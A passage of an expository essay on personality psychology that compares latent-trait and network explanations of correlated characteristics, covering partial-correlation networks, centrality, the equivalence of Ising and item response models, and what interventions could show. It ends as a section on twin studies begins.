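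They applied the method to data from 964 people, mostly young women, who had answered a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire. The network had 24 nodes, one for each of the four facets of the six traits. Each facet score was the average of two or three items. The method kept 138 of the 276 possible edges. 98 were positive, with an average strength of .11, and 40 were negative, with an average strength of .07.

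These edges have no direction. The standard methods for finding directed networks assume that influence never runs in a circle, so that if parties lead to friendships, friendships can't lead to parties. Because such circles are central to the network view, Costantini and colleagues use undirected networks. An edge between prudence and patience doesn't show whether prudence affects patience, patience affects prudence, or both.

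### Edges that are not influences

Costantini and colleagues acknowledge that an edge may reflect something other than an influence, such as a logical relation between the items or a latent variable missing from the network. For example, if a single underlying kindness produced the answers to all three kindness items, holding "comfort" constant would not hold kindness constant, because one answer measures it imperfectly. "Well-being" and "at ease" would still correlate, and the analyst would draw an edge between them.

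Holding other items constant can even create an edge. Suppose sociability and ambition are unrelated, but both make people go to professional networking events. Among people who go equally often, the less sociable ones will tend to be more ambitious, since something other than sociability must have led them to go. The network will then show a negative edge between sociability and ambition, although neither affects the other.

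Critics of the network view also point to items that mean nearly the same thing. "I like parties" and "I enjoy parties" will have a thick edge between them, but nobody thinks that liking parties causes enjoying them. Defenders can reply that both items measure one component, so researchers should merge them. But they then have to decide which items are near-synonyms, and the single characteristic that the merged items measure is a common cause of the answers to both. The network view therefore still includes small common causes, at the level of single characteristics, and excludes only large ones.

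Logical links are harder to deal with. If liking parties consists partly of liking people, then someone who comes to like people more will also like parties more, just as a total rises when one of its parts does. Cramer and colleagues include such links because they help explain why characteristics go together. But they aren't evidence that one behaviour produces another, and a network drawn from questionnaires doesn't show which edges are logical.

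### Whether networks replicate

A network estimated from one sample is of little use if another sample produces a different one. In 2017, Miriam Forbes and colleagues estimated networks of depression and anxiety symptoms in two large national surveys and concluded that the details replicated poorly, including which edges appeared and which symptoms were most central. In a reanalysis the same year, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues argued that some of the original analyses contained errors. After correcting these, they found that the networks from the two surveys were very similar.

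Part of the disagreement is about what counts as replication, so both groups can be right about the same data. Borsboom and colleagues emphasised the overall resemblance between two networks, which depends mostly on the strong edges, while Forbes and colleagues focused on the individual edges and rankings that researchers interpret.

The overall structure of a network like the HEXACO one deserves some trust, but an explanation that depends on a single weak edge doesn't. With 964 people and 22 other facets held constant, chance alone can easily move a partial correlation by .06 in either direction. An edge of .30 would almost certainly appear again in a new sample of that size, but an edge of .07, the average for the negative edges, might double or disappear.

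### Centrality and change

Much of the practical appeal of networks comes from centrality measures, which describe how important a node is. Strength is the sum of a node's edges, ignoring their signs. The other two common measures use distance, with stronger edges treated as shorter. For example, an edge of .50 has a length of 2, and an edge of .10 has a length of 10. A node has high closeness when its shortest paths to all the other nodes are short. Its betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it.

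In the HEXACO network, prudence, a facet of conscientiousness, had the highest closeness. Costantini and colleagues infer that a change almost anywhere in the network can easily make a person more prudent or more reckless, and that a change in prudence should bring important changes elsewhere. Fairness, a facet of honesty-humility, had the highest strength and betweenness, because it connects the other facets of its trait to the rest of personality. They speculate that if someone is greedy, immodest and insincere but still fair, the dishonesty will spread less easily to the rest of that person's character. Modesty had only four neighbours, most of which were linked to one another, so blocking its edges would make little difference.

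They also tested whether the network was a "small world", with tight clusters and unusually short paths between them, as an earlier study had found for psychiatric symptoms. It was not, and they suggest that this protects people, because trouble in one part of a personality can't quickly reach all the others. This interpretation is doubtful because they compared the network with random networks that had equally many edges. When half of all possible edges are present, nearly every pair of nodes is at most two steps apart, so a network can fail this test and still have short paths.

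The predictions about change assume that characteristics joined by an edge influence each other. Suppose three characteristics each affect a fourth, which affects nothing. The fourth will have the greatest strength, but changing it won't change the others. In 2019, Fabian Dablander and Max Hinne simulated networks in which they knew every cause and effect, and found that the usual centrality measures were a poor guide to which nodes had the most influence.

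A common cause can also make a node central. Among the kindness items, "comfort" has a strength of .77, against .56 for "well-being" and .59 for "at ease". It also has the highest loading in a one-factor model fitted to the same three correlations. A network researcher might choose to train "comfort" because changing it should change the others most. But if one underlying kindness produces all three, "comfort" is just the item that reflects kindness best, and training it alone would not change the others.

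Network researchers can reply that centrality only suggests where to intervene, and that the intervention is the test. The prediction about prudence is specific enough to test this way. In the HEXACO network, patience, sociability and social self-esteem were closer to prudence than the other facets of conscientiousness were. If a training programme made people more prudent, those three facets should change noticeably, although closeness ignores the signs of the connections and so can't be used to predict the direction. If the programme instead raised an underlying conscientiousness, the other facets of conscientiousness, such as organisation and diligence, should change most.

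## Views that combine the two

The common-cause view and the network view conflict only if one of them has to explain every correlation. Liking parties, for example, could depend on an underlying extraversion and also make a person more talkative. Mottus and Allerhand see no reason to exclude unobserved causes from a network, because a network already contains common causes. Any characteristic that affects two others is a common cause of both, and it is called "underlying" rather than shown as a node only when researchers haven't measured it.

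### Forces and links

Mottus and Allerhand sketch a framework that has room for both kinds of cause. It starts from their geometrical picture, in which a person's scores define an arrow, but now the arrow can move. The rule for each step is

y*ₜ* = y*ₜ*₋₁W

Here y is the list of a person's scores, and W is a table of the strength of the link from each characteristic to every other. A characteristic's new score is the sum of all the old scores, each multiplied by the strength of its link to that characteristic. W also links each characteristic to itself, which makes the characteristic resist change. If these self-links are all 1 and the other links are all 0, the scores never change.

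The arrows move because forces pull on them. A force can be an environment that rewards certain characteristics, the influence of other people, a genetic baseline or an underlying trait. Each force has a direction in the same space, and together the forces add up to a target, v. Mottus and Allerhand then build the links from the target. In their simplest version, the link between characteristics *i* and *j* works out as

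w*ᵢⱼ* = v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ* / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v*ₖ*²)

Suppose a woman's target scores are 2 for liking parties, 2 for talking and 1 for cheerfulness. The link between two characteristics is the product of their targets divided by the sum of all three squared targets, which is 9. The link from parties to talking is therefore 4/9, and the link from parties to cheerfulness is 2/9. If she starts at 3 on liking parties and at the average, zero, on the other two, one step takes her to 1.33, 1.33 and 0.67. These scores have the same proportions as the target, and further steps don't change them. The forces determine which characteristics end up high together, and the links pass a change in one characteristic to the rest. If many people have similar targets, their scores fall close to one line, and a factor analysis finds a trait.

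This simple version has two problems. Reversing the target to −2, −2 and −1 leaves every link unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. A force towards introversion would therefore leave the woman as fond of parties as a force towards extraversion. The formula sets the levels of her characteristics relative to one another, but their overall level depends on where she started. The formula also makes brief influences permanent, whereas Mottus and Allerhand expect the effect of a push on one characteristic to fade as the others pull it back. Adding the forces directly to the scores, and using W only for links that are weak enough, would solve both problems. Mottus and Allerhand present the framework as a conceptual sketch and acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate it from data.

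### Traits with links added

Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, developed models that researchers can estimate and that address a weakness in each approach. The one-factor model requires local independence, which many questionnaires violate. For example, a health questionnaire includes one item on whether people can walk a few hundred metres and another on whether they can walk more than a kilometre. Anyone who can do the second can do the first, so the two answers are related even among people with the same underlying level of health. In a network model, a latent variable behind the items will usually create an edge between every pair of them, so the edges no longer identify specific relationships between items.

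Their first model, the residual network, keeps the traits and adds links between the items' specific parts. For two items that depend on the same trait,

correlation*ᵢⱼ* = λ*ᵢ* × λ*ⱼ* + c*ᵢⱼ*

where c*ᵢⱼ* is what the specific parts contribute. Local independence sets it to zero. If two items have loadings of .60 and .70 and correlate .55, the trait accounts for .42 and the specific parts for the other .13.

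Researchers have long allowed a few such exceptions, usually adding them one at a time until the model fits. Epskamp and colleagues instead treat the specific parts as a small network, in which a few links can explain many correlations. If the specific parts of items A and B have a partial correlation of .33, and so do those of B and C, then those of A and C will correlate about .12 even without a direct link. One of their examples is a pair of agreeableness items, "Am indifferent to the feelings of others" and "Inquire about others' well-being". Agreeableness may affect both answers, but people who are indifferent to others' feelings also have less reason to ask about them.

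In the second model, the latent network, the links run between the latent variables. For example, extraversion might affect openness, while each still produces its own characteristics. Because several items measure each node, this model also corrects for the imprecision of single answers. If the links are causal, the residual network allows the shy man who has learned to enjoy parties to become more talkative as a result, while the latent network allows this only if the training also raised his extraversion.

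Epskamp and colleagues tested whether a search program could find the residual links in simulated data. They simulated two traits with five items each and a chain of links among the items. The program rarely added a false link at any sample size, and with more than 250 people it found most of the true ones. But the researchers had specified which items belonged to which trait, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when this assignment is wrong, or when the program adds a link between two items that are related only through a narrower trait.

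Researchers have also applied the approach to animals. Martin, Massen and colleagues (2019), in *The EGA + GNM framework*, studied behavioural syndromes, which are groups of correlated behaviours that differ consistently between individuals. They observed social behaviour and arousal in common marmosets, a species of small monkey. They used a network method to find clusters of behaviours, which suggested the latent variables, and then fitted models with both latent variables and direct links. These models scored better than factor analysis on measures that weigh fit against complexity. In these models, latent variables contributed to a sociability cluster and an arousal cluster, and a positive link between grooming others and activity level connected the two clusters.

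The researchers observed the animals directly, so similarly worded questions can't explain the correlation. But they did not make any marmoset groom more, so they offer the causal link only as a hypothesis. Their result is stronger evidence against factor models without direct links than for any particular link.

### Shared goals, abilities and expectations

Another way to combine the views is to replace the single underlying trait with many smaller causes. In *How Functionalist and Process Approaches to Behavior Can Explain Trait Covariation*, Wood, Gardner and Harms (2015) argue that people do something more often if they find it easy, expect it to have certain results and value those results. In their example, Ramona keeps her room cleaner than Beatrice, perhaps because she is better at organising things, gets more approval from her parents for a clean room or cares more about their approval.

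Two behaviours go together when the same ability, expectation or value affects both. Suppose seeing other people in a positive light has an effect of .30 on assertiveness and .40 on sociability. It then adds .30 × .40, or .12, to the correlation between them. If the two correlate .49, four unrelated causes of this size would account for nearly all of that correlation. The others might include social skill and enjoying attention.

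This account also explains how two behaviours can share causes and still not correlate. Assertiveness and politeness, for example, may have a correlation near zero because the effects of their shared causes cancel out. Wanting power makes people more assertive and less polite, while seeing others positively makes them more assertive and more polite. In the one-factor model, a zero correlation means that at least one of the two items doesn't depend on the factor.

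To find such causes, Wood and colleagues first gave 529 students personality questionnaires and held 52 interviews with those who scored highest or lowest on each trait. They asked these students why they behaved as they did, and asked others to explain the behaviour of someone they knew. This produced 1,985 reasons, which they reduced to 463. Another 511 students then rated themselves on the reasons and on ten kinds of behaviour. A second study used existing data from a community sample that included ratings by people close to the participants. Expecting good things of other people, having self-control and liking order were each related to a wide range of behaviours in both studies, and in both self-ratings and ratings by others.

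Explaining behaviour by these causes is less circular than explaining it by an underlying trait, because researchers can measure the causes separately from the behaviour. Ordinary questionnaires often combine a possible cause and its effect in the same score. An extraversion scale, for example, may ask both whether people enjoy company and whether they seek it out. But the studies are correlational, and people's explanations of their own behaviour may be wrong. Friendly people may also expect friendliness because others have been friendly to them. Wood and colleagues allow for such feedback, since they think behaviours become more common when they have useful effects. The shared causes can therefore be part of a network, in which behaviour changes expectations and expectations change other behaviours.

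An earlier draft, Wood and Hensler's *How a Functionalist Understanding of Behavior Can Explain Trait Variation and Covariation*, argued that latent factors "serve no role as causes of behavior". The 2015 article is more open to reconciling the two approaches. This seems wiser, because evidence of many small causes doesn't rule out a large one.

The functional account predicts that an intervention's effects depend on what it changes. Teaching a shy man social skills should make him both more sociable and more assertive, because both become easier. Paying him to attend parties should change little else, unless he finds company easier or more rewarding than he expected.

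### Letting an algorithm draw the arrows

Causal-discovery algorithms try to infer from the data which variables cause which, instead of relying on researchers to decide in advance what kinds of cause to look for. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents one that allows causal links between items, between latent variables, and between items and latent variables.

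In a one-factor model, certain products of the correlations among four items must be equal. Their algorithm extends this test to larger groups of items, where similar conditions show how many variables connect two sets of items. The algorithm first finds pairs of items that stay related whichever other items it holds constant. It then looks for groups whose correlations imply hidden variables, and finally checks whether to split any of these groups.

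Dong and colleagues applied it to the answers of nearly 20,000 people to 50 Big Five items. Most items from the same trait were grouped together. Some arrows connected latent variables, from conscientiousness to agreeableness and from agreeableness to extraversion, and a second method helped determine their direction. Other arrows connected items, such as from "I have a rich vocabulary" to "I use difficult words", and from "I often feel blue" to "I have frequent mood swings" and on to "I change my mood a lot". They conclude that the result reconciles the two views.

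The arrows between items are weak evidence for the network view. The two items about changing moods mean nearly the same thing, and Dong and colleagues suggest that some arrows may show one answer influencing a later one, which would be an effect of filling in the questionnaire.

More surprisingly, Dong and colleagues found no latent variable for neuroticism. They suggest that "I often feel blue" may capture the trait so well that no hidden variable is needed. But *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) applied a different algorithm to the first five items for each trait in the same data set and recovered all five traits. Some items depended on several traits. "I feel comfortable around people", for example, depended on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These 25 items did not include the three mood items that Dong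 and colleagues had linked in a chain, so the choice of items may explain part of the difference. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) also reports both hidden variables and links between answers, but it uses the same algorithm as Dong and colleagues on the same kind of data, so it adds little independent support.

The arrows also depend on strong assumptions. All effects must be linear, and there can be no feedback. Effects must not cancel exactly, but Wood and colleagues expect shared causes to cancel out, at least roughly, whenever two behaviours don't correlate. Each hidden variable needs enough items and neighbours to be detectable, and it cannot belong to a group of three variables that are all directly connected. The method therefore isn't guaranteed to work if conscientiousness affects extraversion both directly and through agreeableness.

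When these conditions fail, the algorithm may miss a hidden variable or draw a wrong graph, and it makes mistakes even when they hold. In simulations with 10,000 cases and the most complicated graphs, it scored .80 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of true connections it found with the share of its reported connections that were true.

### Whether such a model can be wrong

The main objection to combining both kinds of cause is that the resulting theory can fit almost any data. Mottus and Allerhand say that in principle there is "no limit to the flexibility" of their framework. They mean this as a strength, but a theory that allows any outcome can't predict which one will occur.

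Models like those of Epskamp and colleagues become harder to test as links between items are added. With ten items, a one-factor model uses ten loadings to fit 45 correlations, which leaves 35 degrees of freedom. Each added link removes one. With 35 links, the model has as many adjustable quantities as correlations, so a perfect fit would not be evidence for the model. With five links, it has 30 degrees of freedom and can still fail to fit the data.

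However, this way of counting ignores the search for the links. There are more than 1.2 million ways to choose five links from 45. If a program tries many of them and keeps the best, the model will fit better than this way of counting suggests. A good fit to the data used to choose the links is therefore weak evidence for the model.

Researchers can remedy this by settling on a model before testing it. For example, they can find the links in one half of a large sample and test them in the other half, without adding any more. The model then predicts that any two items without a link will be unrelated when the traits and the other items are held constant. If many of these predictions fail, the model is wrong. Researchers can also measure the proposed causes separately, as Wood and colleagues do, and test whether each cause is related to the behaviours it is supposed to explain.

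Passing these tests would show that the pattern of correlations is stable, but other causes could produce the same pattern. A combined model makes a riskier prediction about interventions. Training one characteristic should change only the characteristics linked to it, directly or through others, and the distant ones less than the near ones, unless the training also raises the trait. The model would be wrong if training people to enjoy parties left extraversion unchanged but affected characteristics with no direct or indirect link to enjoying parties.

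## Why correlations cannot decide, and what interventions would show

Predictions about interventions matter because an underlying trait and a network can produce exactly the same correlations. When they do, even a very large questionnaire study can't show which one is responsible.

### One set of correlations, two explanations

Suppose liking parties, talking a lot and making friends easily all depend on one underlying trait, extraversion, with made-up loadings of .80, .70 and .60. Under local independence, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so parties and talking correlate at .56, parties and friends at .48, and talking and friends at .42.

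A network researcher who sees only these correlations will calculate partial correlations from them. For parties and talking, with friends held constant, the result is

(.56 − .48 × .42) / √[(1 − .48²)(1 − .42²)] = .45

The other two are .33 between parties and friends, and .21 between talking and friends. These three edges contain all the information in the original correlations. To see this, write the network as the best prediction of each characteristic from the other two, in standard deviations from the average:

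talking = 0.466 × parties + 0.196 × friends

friends = 0.357 × parties + 0.220 × talking

For people one standard deviation above average in liking parties, both equations hold only if talking is 0.56 and friends is 0.48, the correlations the example started with. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their averages, variances and correlations describe them completely, so the two models fit every possible sample equally well.

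Miriam Forbes and colleagues objected that partial correlations remove whatever the items have in common. In *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, Waldorp and Marsman (2020) point out that if this were true, data from a one-factor model would give a network with no edges. But in the example, all three edges are present because no item measures extraversion perfectly.

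### The general result for yes/no items

The same equivalence holds for yes/no answers. Psychologists often analyse these with item response models, in which the chance of a "yes" depends on one or more latent variables. The network counterpart is the Ising model. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) show in *Network Psychometrics* that every Ising network has a matching item response model that gives each pattern of answers the same probability as the network does.

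Let x*ᵢ* be 1 if the answer to item *i* is yes and −1 if it is no. In the Ising model, the probability of a pattern of answers is proportional to

exp(Σ*ᵢ* τ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ* + Σ*ᵢ*﹤*ⱼ* ω*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*)

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, τ*ᵢ* is item *i*'s tendency to get a yes answer, apart from its links to other items, and ω*ᵢⱼ* is the strength of the link between items *i* and *j*. The second sum counts each pair once. Since x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ* is 1 when two answers match and −1 when they differ, a positive link makes matching answers more likely.

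The proof is easiest when each link is the product of two item weights, ω*ᵢⱼ* = a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*. Let s be the weighted total of the answers, Σ*ᵢ* a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*. Squaring s gives each product a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ* twice, plus the squares a*ᵢ*²x*ᵢ*². These squares equal a*ᵢ*² whatever the answers are, because x*ᵢ*² is always 1. Therefore

Σ*ᵢ*﹤*ⱼ* ω*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ* = s²/2 − Σ*ᵢ* a*ᵢ*²/2

The last term is the same for every pattern, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The links now enter only through exp(s²/2), which can be rewritten as an integral over a new variable θ:

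exp(s²/2) = ∫ exp(sθ − θ²/2) dθ / √(2π)

This is true because sθ − θ²/2 equals s²/2 − (θ − s)²/2, and the area under a normal curve centred on s is one. Putting the integral back into the model makes the probability of a pattern proportional to

∫ Π*ᵢ* exp[x*ᵢ*(τ*ᵢ* + a*ᵢ*θ)] × exp(−θ²/2) dθ

The symbol Π*ᵢ* means that the expression is a product with one factor for each item, so the answers are independent for any fixed θ. This property is called local independence. The chance of a yes to item *i* is 1 / (1 + exp[−2(τ*ᵢ* + a*ᵢ*θ)]), the standard form in item response models. The network has become a latent variable model, with a*ᵢ* as a loading.

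Most networks have links that aren't simple products, but any set of links can be written as a sum of such products, each with its own θ, if we add strong enough links from items to themselves. These self-links change no probabilities, again because x*ᵢ*² is always 1. A network of ten items never needs more than nine latent variables.

The match is exact only if θ follows a mixture of normal curves, with one curve for each pattern of answers. With weak links the mixture looks much like a single normal curve, but with strong links it can have two peaks. Researchers usually assume a single normal curve, so the item response models they fit are often close to an Ising network but not identical to one.

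The matching model may also be hard to believe. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of a network of three items, with links of 0.5 between the first and second and between the second and third. The matching model needs two latent variables. On the scale used above, the items have weights of 0.59, 0.84 and 0.59 on the first latent variable, and 0.59, zero and −0.59 on the second. The link between the first and second items comes from their weights on the first latent variable, 0.59 × 0.84 = 0.50. For the first and third items, the contributions of the two latent variables cancel out, so there is no link. The second latent variable exists only to remove a link that the first would otherwise create, and few psychologists would propose a trait like that.

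Van Bork and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, argue that latent variable models with a few traits and networks with a few links, the kinds psychologists actually defend, are mostly not equivalent, so data can sometimes distinguish between them. A network with some missing links is usually equivalent to a model with almost as many latent variables as items. A one-factor model is equivalent to a network in which every item is linked to every other and a few loadings determine the strengths of all the links.

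Maarten Marsman and colleagues, among others, have extended these connections between the two traditions. They used an existing item response model to build a network model for items with several ordered answers, such as a scale from "inaccurate" to "accurate". Network models and latent variable models for repeated measurements also resemble each other closely, so following people over time doesn't automatically show whether a common cause or a network explains the correlations.

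### A third explanation

Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, add that characteristics may be unrelated in the population but correlated among the people studied, because the characteristics affect who ends up in the study. This explanation involves neither an underlying trait nor links between the characteristics.

Suppose 400 people answer two yes/no items, and 100 give each of the four possible combinations of answers, so the items don't correlate. In Kruis and Maris's formula, the chance of selection into the study is proportional to exp(s²/2), where s is the weighted sum of a person's answers, coded 1 for yes and −1 for no. If both weights are one, s is 2 or −2 when the answers match and zero when they don't, so people with matching answers are about seven times as likely to be selected. If all 200 of them enter the study, about 27 of the other 200 will.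 Among these 227 people, the items correlate .76. An Ising network with a single link of strength 1 gives the same correlation, and so does the corresponding item response model.

This kind of selection favours people whose answers are all high or all low. It would occur if a researcher recruited only very outgoing and very withdrawn people. Admitting everyone above a certain total score would instead tend to make the correlations more negative, because people with a low score on one characteristic would need a high score on another to get in. Selection is therefore a poor explanation for positive correlations in surveys of the general population, though it may matter in studies of unusual groups.

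The three explanations also lead to different interpretations of the same result. Kruis and Maris imagine that managers score higher on certain questionnaire items than other people with the same level of the trait. A common-cause theorist would call those items biased. A network researcher would suspect that the network is missing a node. Under the selection explanation, the items may show what companies look for in a manager.

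Kruis and Maris conclude that there is only one model, with three interpretations. All three interpretations give the same probabilities, but they imply different results if someone changes one of the characteristics.

### What correlations can still rule out

Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2018) proved that if a single underlying trait produces all the items, every partial correlation lies between zero and the ordinary correlation. In the three-item example, one pair has a partial correlation of .45, which lies between zero and its ordinary correlation of .56, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

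When a network has missing links, a one-factor model may be unable to reproduce its correlations with a hidden trait. Suppose parties and talking correlate .56, talking and friends correlate .42, and parties and friends are connected only through talking. Parties and friends will then correlate .56 × .42, or about .24, and their partial correlation controlling for talking will be zero. A one-factor model can reproduce these correlations only if talking has a loading of 1. Talking would then be a perfect measure of extraversion, so the trait would no longer be hidden.

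Even without chance variation, a true zero is hard to identify, because a one-factor model with many items predicts very small partial correlations. If every loading is .70, the partial correlations are .33 with three items, .10 with ten and .03 with thirty.

Van Bork and colleagues therefore designed a test around the other two violations: partial correlations with the opposite sign to the ordinary correlation, and partial correlations stronger than the ordinary one. The test calculates the share of item pairs that show either violation. It then fits a one-factor model and a sparse network (one with many missing links), and simulates 1,000 data sets from each. The test selects the model that more often produces the observed share of violations.

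They tried the test on simulated data with ten items. When one factor had produced the data, the test was correct in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. When a network with half of its possible links had produced the data, the test was correct in 43 per cent of cases with 200 people, 83 per cent with 500 and 94 per cent with 2,000. With five items, it was correct for network data in only 61 per cent of cases, even with 2,000 people.

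These networks had both positive and negative links. If every link is positive, as one might expect if the characteristics of extraversion strengthen one another, the true partial correlations never change sign or exceed the ordinary ones. The test would then have to rely on chance variation where links are missing. The true partial correlation there is zero, so the sample estimate will be negative about half the time.

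Van Bork and colleagues also applied the test to 414 people's answers to a nine-item procrastination questionnaire. Earlier studies had concluded that a single factor was enough for this questionnaire. The observed share of violations was about 12 times as probable under the best-fitting network (.246) as under the best-fitting one-factor model (.020). Allowing a second factor for the reverse-worded items made little difference.

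This is good evidence against a single cause of all nine answers, but weaker evidence for a network. The test compared the network model with only two alternatives, neither of which included narrower traits or a few direct links alongside the main trait, so the network model could be the best of the three and still be wrong.

### Intervening on the example

The three characteristics discussed earlier correlate .56, .48 and .42. Someone who learns that a woman likes parties one standard deviation more than average should expect her to be 0.56 standard deviations above average in talking, whichever explanation is right. Lauritzen, in *Causal Inference from Graphical Models*, distinguishes conditioning by observation, as in this example, from conditioning by intervention. The explanations differ only in what they predict under intervention.

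Suppose an experiment raises people's liking for parties by one standard deviation and keeps it there. If extraversion produces liking for parties, talking and making friends, and the experiment doesn't change extraversion, then talking and making friends won't change either.

In the network, the two prediction equations now describe how people respond. Talking first rises to 0.466. Making friends then rises to 0.357 + 0.220 × 0.466, or about 0.46, which raises talking to about 0.56. After a few more rounds, talking settles at 0.56 and making friends at 0.48. If the experiment then stopped keeping people's liking for parties high, all three would drift back to their usual levels, so the result depends on whether researchers measure talking and making friends during the intervention or months later.

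Using the equations this way requires an assumption about where the correlations came from. Lauritzen and Richardson (2002), in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations*, warn that it is easy to give graphs with undirected links plausible but mistaken causal readings. In the reading they defend, each characteristic keeps readjusting to the current levels of the others, with fresh random variation each time, and the correlations are those present once this process reaches equilibrium. An intervention holds one characteristic at a fixed value while the others keep readjusting. The others then settle where they would be among people who happened to have that value without the intervention. Green (2001), in *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, describes this connection between intervening and ordinary conditioning as central to their argument.

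Other kinds of feedback give different numbers. In the mutualism model with four characteristics and every M at 0.2, each pair correlates .67, but holding one characteristic a standard deviation higher raises the others by only 0.33 standard deviations. People in this model differ in their lasting limits, and someone's liking for parties may be high partly because their high limit for talking has raised it. This influence of talking on parties contributes to the correlation but not to the effect of holding liking for parties higher in an experiment.

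Influence may also run in only one direction. Suppose that liking parties affects talking with a strength of 0.56 and making friends with a strength of 0.357, and that talking affects making friends with a strength of 0.220, with no influence in return. This one-way network reproduces the same three correlations. It also gives the same prediction as the symmetric network for what happens when researchers get people to like parties more. To tell the two networks apart, researchers have to get people to talk more and see whether they come to like parties more.

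The table gives the predictions for all three models. Changes are in standard deviations.

| Intervention | Common cause | Symmetric network | One-way network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold liking parties one higher | Talking 0, friends 0 | Talking 0.56, friends 0.48 | Talking 0.56, friends 0.48 |
| Raise the underlying trait by one | Parties 0.80, talking 0.70, friends 0.60 | No such variable | No such variable |
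| Cut the link between parties and talking | No link to cut; correlation stays .56 | Correlation falls to .07 | Correlation falls to 0 |
| Reverse the test: hold talking one higher | Parties 0, friends 0 | Parties 0.56, friends 0.42 | Parties 0, friends 0.22 |

Cutting a link means stopping one characteristic from affecting another without changing either directly. For example, if people talk more because parties give them practice, music too loud for conversation would cut that link. The table's correlations apply if the other links and the random variation stay the same. In the symmetric network, the remaining correlation of .07 comes from the route through making friends. In the common-cause model, the correlation changes only if the trait or the items' specific parts change. For example, parties and talking would correlate .39 instead of .56 in a group whose extraversion varied half as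 much.

A result of zero in the first row would not prove that an underlying trait exists. If selection had produced the correlations, teaching participants to enjoy parties would not make them more talkative either. Researchers could check for selection by measuring people who had not been selected. If selection was the cause, the correlations should disappear in that group.

Changing the characteristics is more useful than comparing their effects. Epskamp and colleagues give an example from depression, where insomnia may cause bags under the eyes but feelings of worthlessness don't. This difference is compatible with both a common cause and a network. They add that independently identifying the latent common cause, for example as a shortage of some substance in the brain, would directly refute the network model.

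Without such an identification, it is unclear what "raising extraversion" means. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol, which is the sum of a type that protects against heart disease and a type that promotes it. Raising the total may help or harm, depending on which type increases. In the symmetric network, a person's extraversion is also just a total, the sum of the three characteristics. If we hold liking for parties 1.00 higher, the total rises by 2.04. If we instead hold making friends 1.07 higher, the total rises by the same amount, but liking for parties rises by only 0.52.

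### Fat-handed interventions

The table assumes that each experiment changes only one thing. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are probably both fat-handed and "soft", meaning they influence a variable without fully controlling it. He writes that we currently lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions.

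A course meant to make people like parties would probably be fat-handed, because participants would also meet strangers, practise conversation and get encouragement from a friendly teacher. Any of these could raise an underlying extraversion, if there is one. Suppose the course raises extraversion by 0.8 standard deviations. Liking for parties then rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the lessons about parties add another 0.36, for a total of 1.00. Talking rises by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and making friends by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The symmetric network predicts the same three increases for a course that directly changes only liking for parties.

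The result depends on how much of the course's effect goes through the trait. If the course doesn't affect the trait, talking stays the same. If it works only through the trait, talking rises by 0.88 when liking for parties rises by 1.00. A single experiment that finds spillover between these limits therefore can't rule out a common cause.

Van Bork and colleagues point out that spillover through a common cause should be proportional to the loadings, while spillover through a network depends on the strength of the paths. This difference can help tell the two apart when many of the network's links are missing. It doesn't help in the three-item example, because 0.56 and 0.48 are in the same ratio as the loadings, 0.70 and 0.60.

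A better approach is to change the same characteristic by several methods. If the other characteristics respond only to liking for parties, then a course, a reward for attending and a change of venue should all produce the same spillover for the same lasting rise in liking. If the spillover comes through an underlying trait, it should vary with how much each method affects that trait. A method that raised liking for parties by 1.00 but extraversion by only 0.2 would raise talking by 0.14, not 0.56. However, similar results are convincing only if the methods are unlikely to share side effects.

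Timing is another clue. If liking parties makes people talk more, talking should increase after the liking does, while a rise in the trait could increase both at once. But detecting the order requires frequent measurements, and a common cause may also act faster on one characteristic than on another.

A soft intervention is less of a problem in this example. If a lasting push raises liking for parties by only 0.50, the symmetric network predicts rises of 0.28 and 0.24 in the other two, the same proportions as before. But detecting these smaller rises requires a larger experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 between a trained and an untrained group, researchers need about 50 people in each group. For a difference of 0.28, they need about 200 in each.

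Even a clean experiment of this kind measures only the average effect. If liking parties raises talkativeness by 1.12 in half of the participants and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is still 0.56. The network would predict that average correctly without describing any of the participants.

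## Twin and genetic evidence: do genes act through the trait?

A questionnaire gives a single correlation between liking parties and talking a lot. Researchers can use twins to split that correlation into genetic and environmental parts. If an underlying extraversion produces both characteristics, genes and experiences can affect them together only by changing a person's extraversion. The genetic parts of the correlations should then follow the same pattern as the environmental parts. Researchers have tested this prediction with twins and, more recently, with measured DNA.

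### How twins separate genes from environment

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Twin researchers usually divide the differences between people into three parts. Additive genetic influences (A) are the summed effects of many genes. The shared environment (C) makes twins who grow up together more alike, and the unshared environment (E) makes them differ. E also includes measurement error.

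Shared and unshared environment differ in their effects on twins, so the same event can count as either. If a divorce makes one twin anxious and leaves the other calm, it counts as unshared environment, even though both twins lived through it.

Let a², c² and e² be the shares of the variation due to A, C and E, so that they add up to one. The correlations between twins are then

*r*(identical) = a² + c²

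*r*(fraternal) = a²/2 + c²

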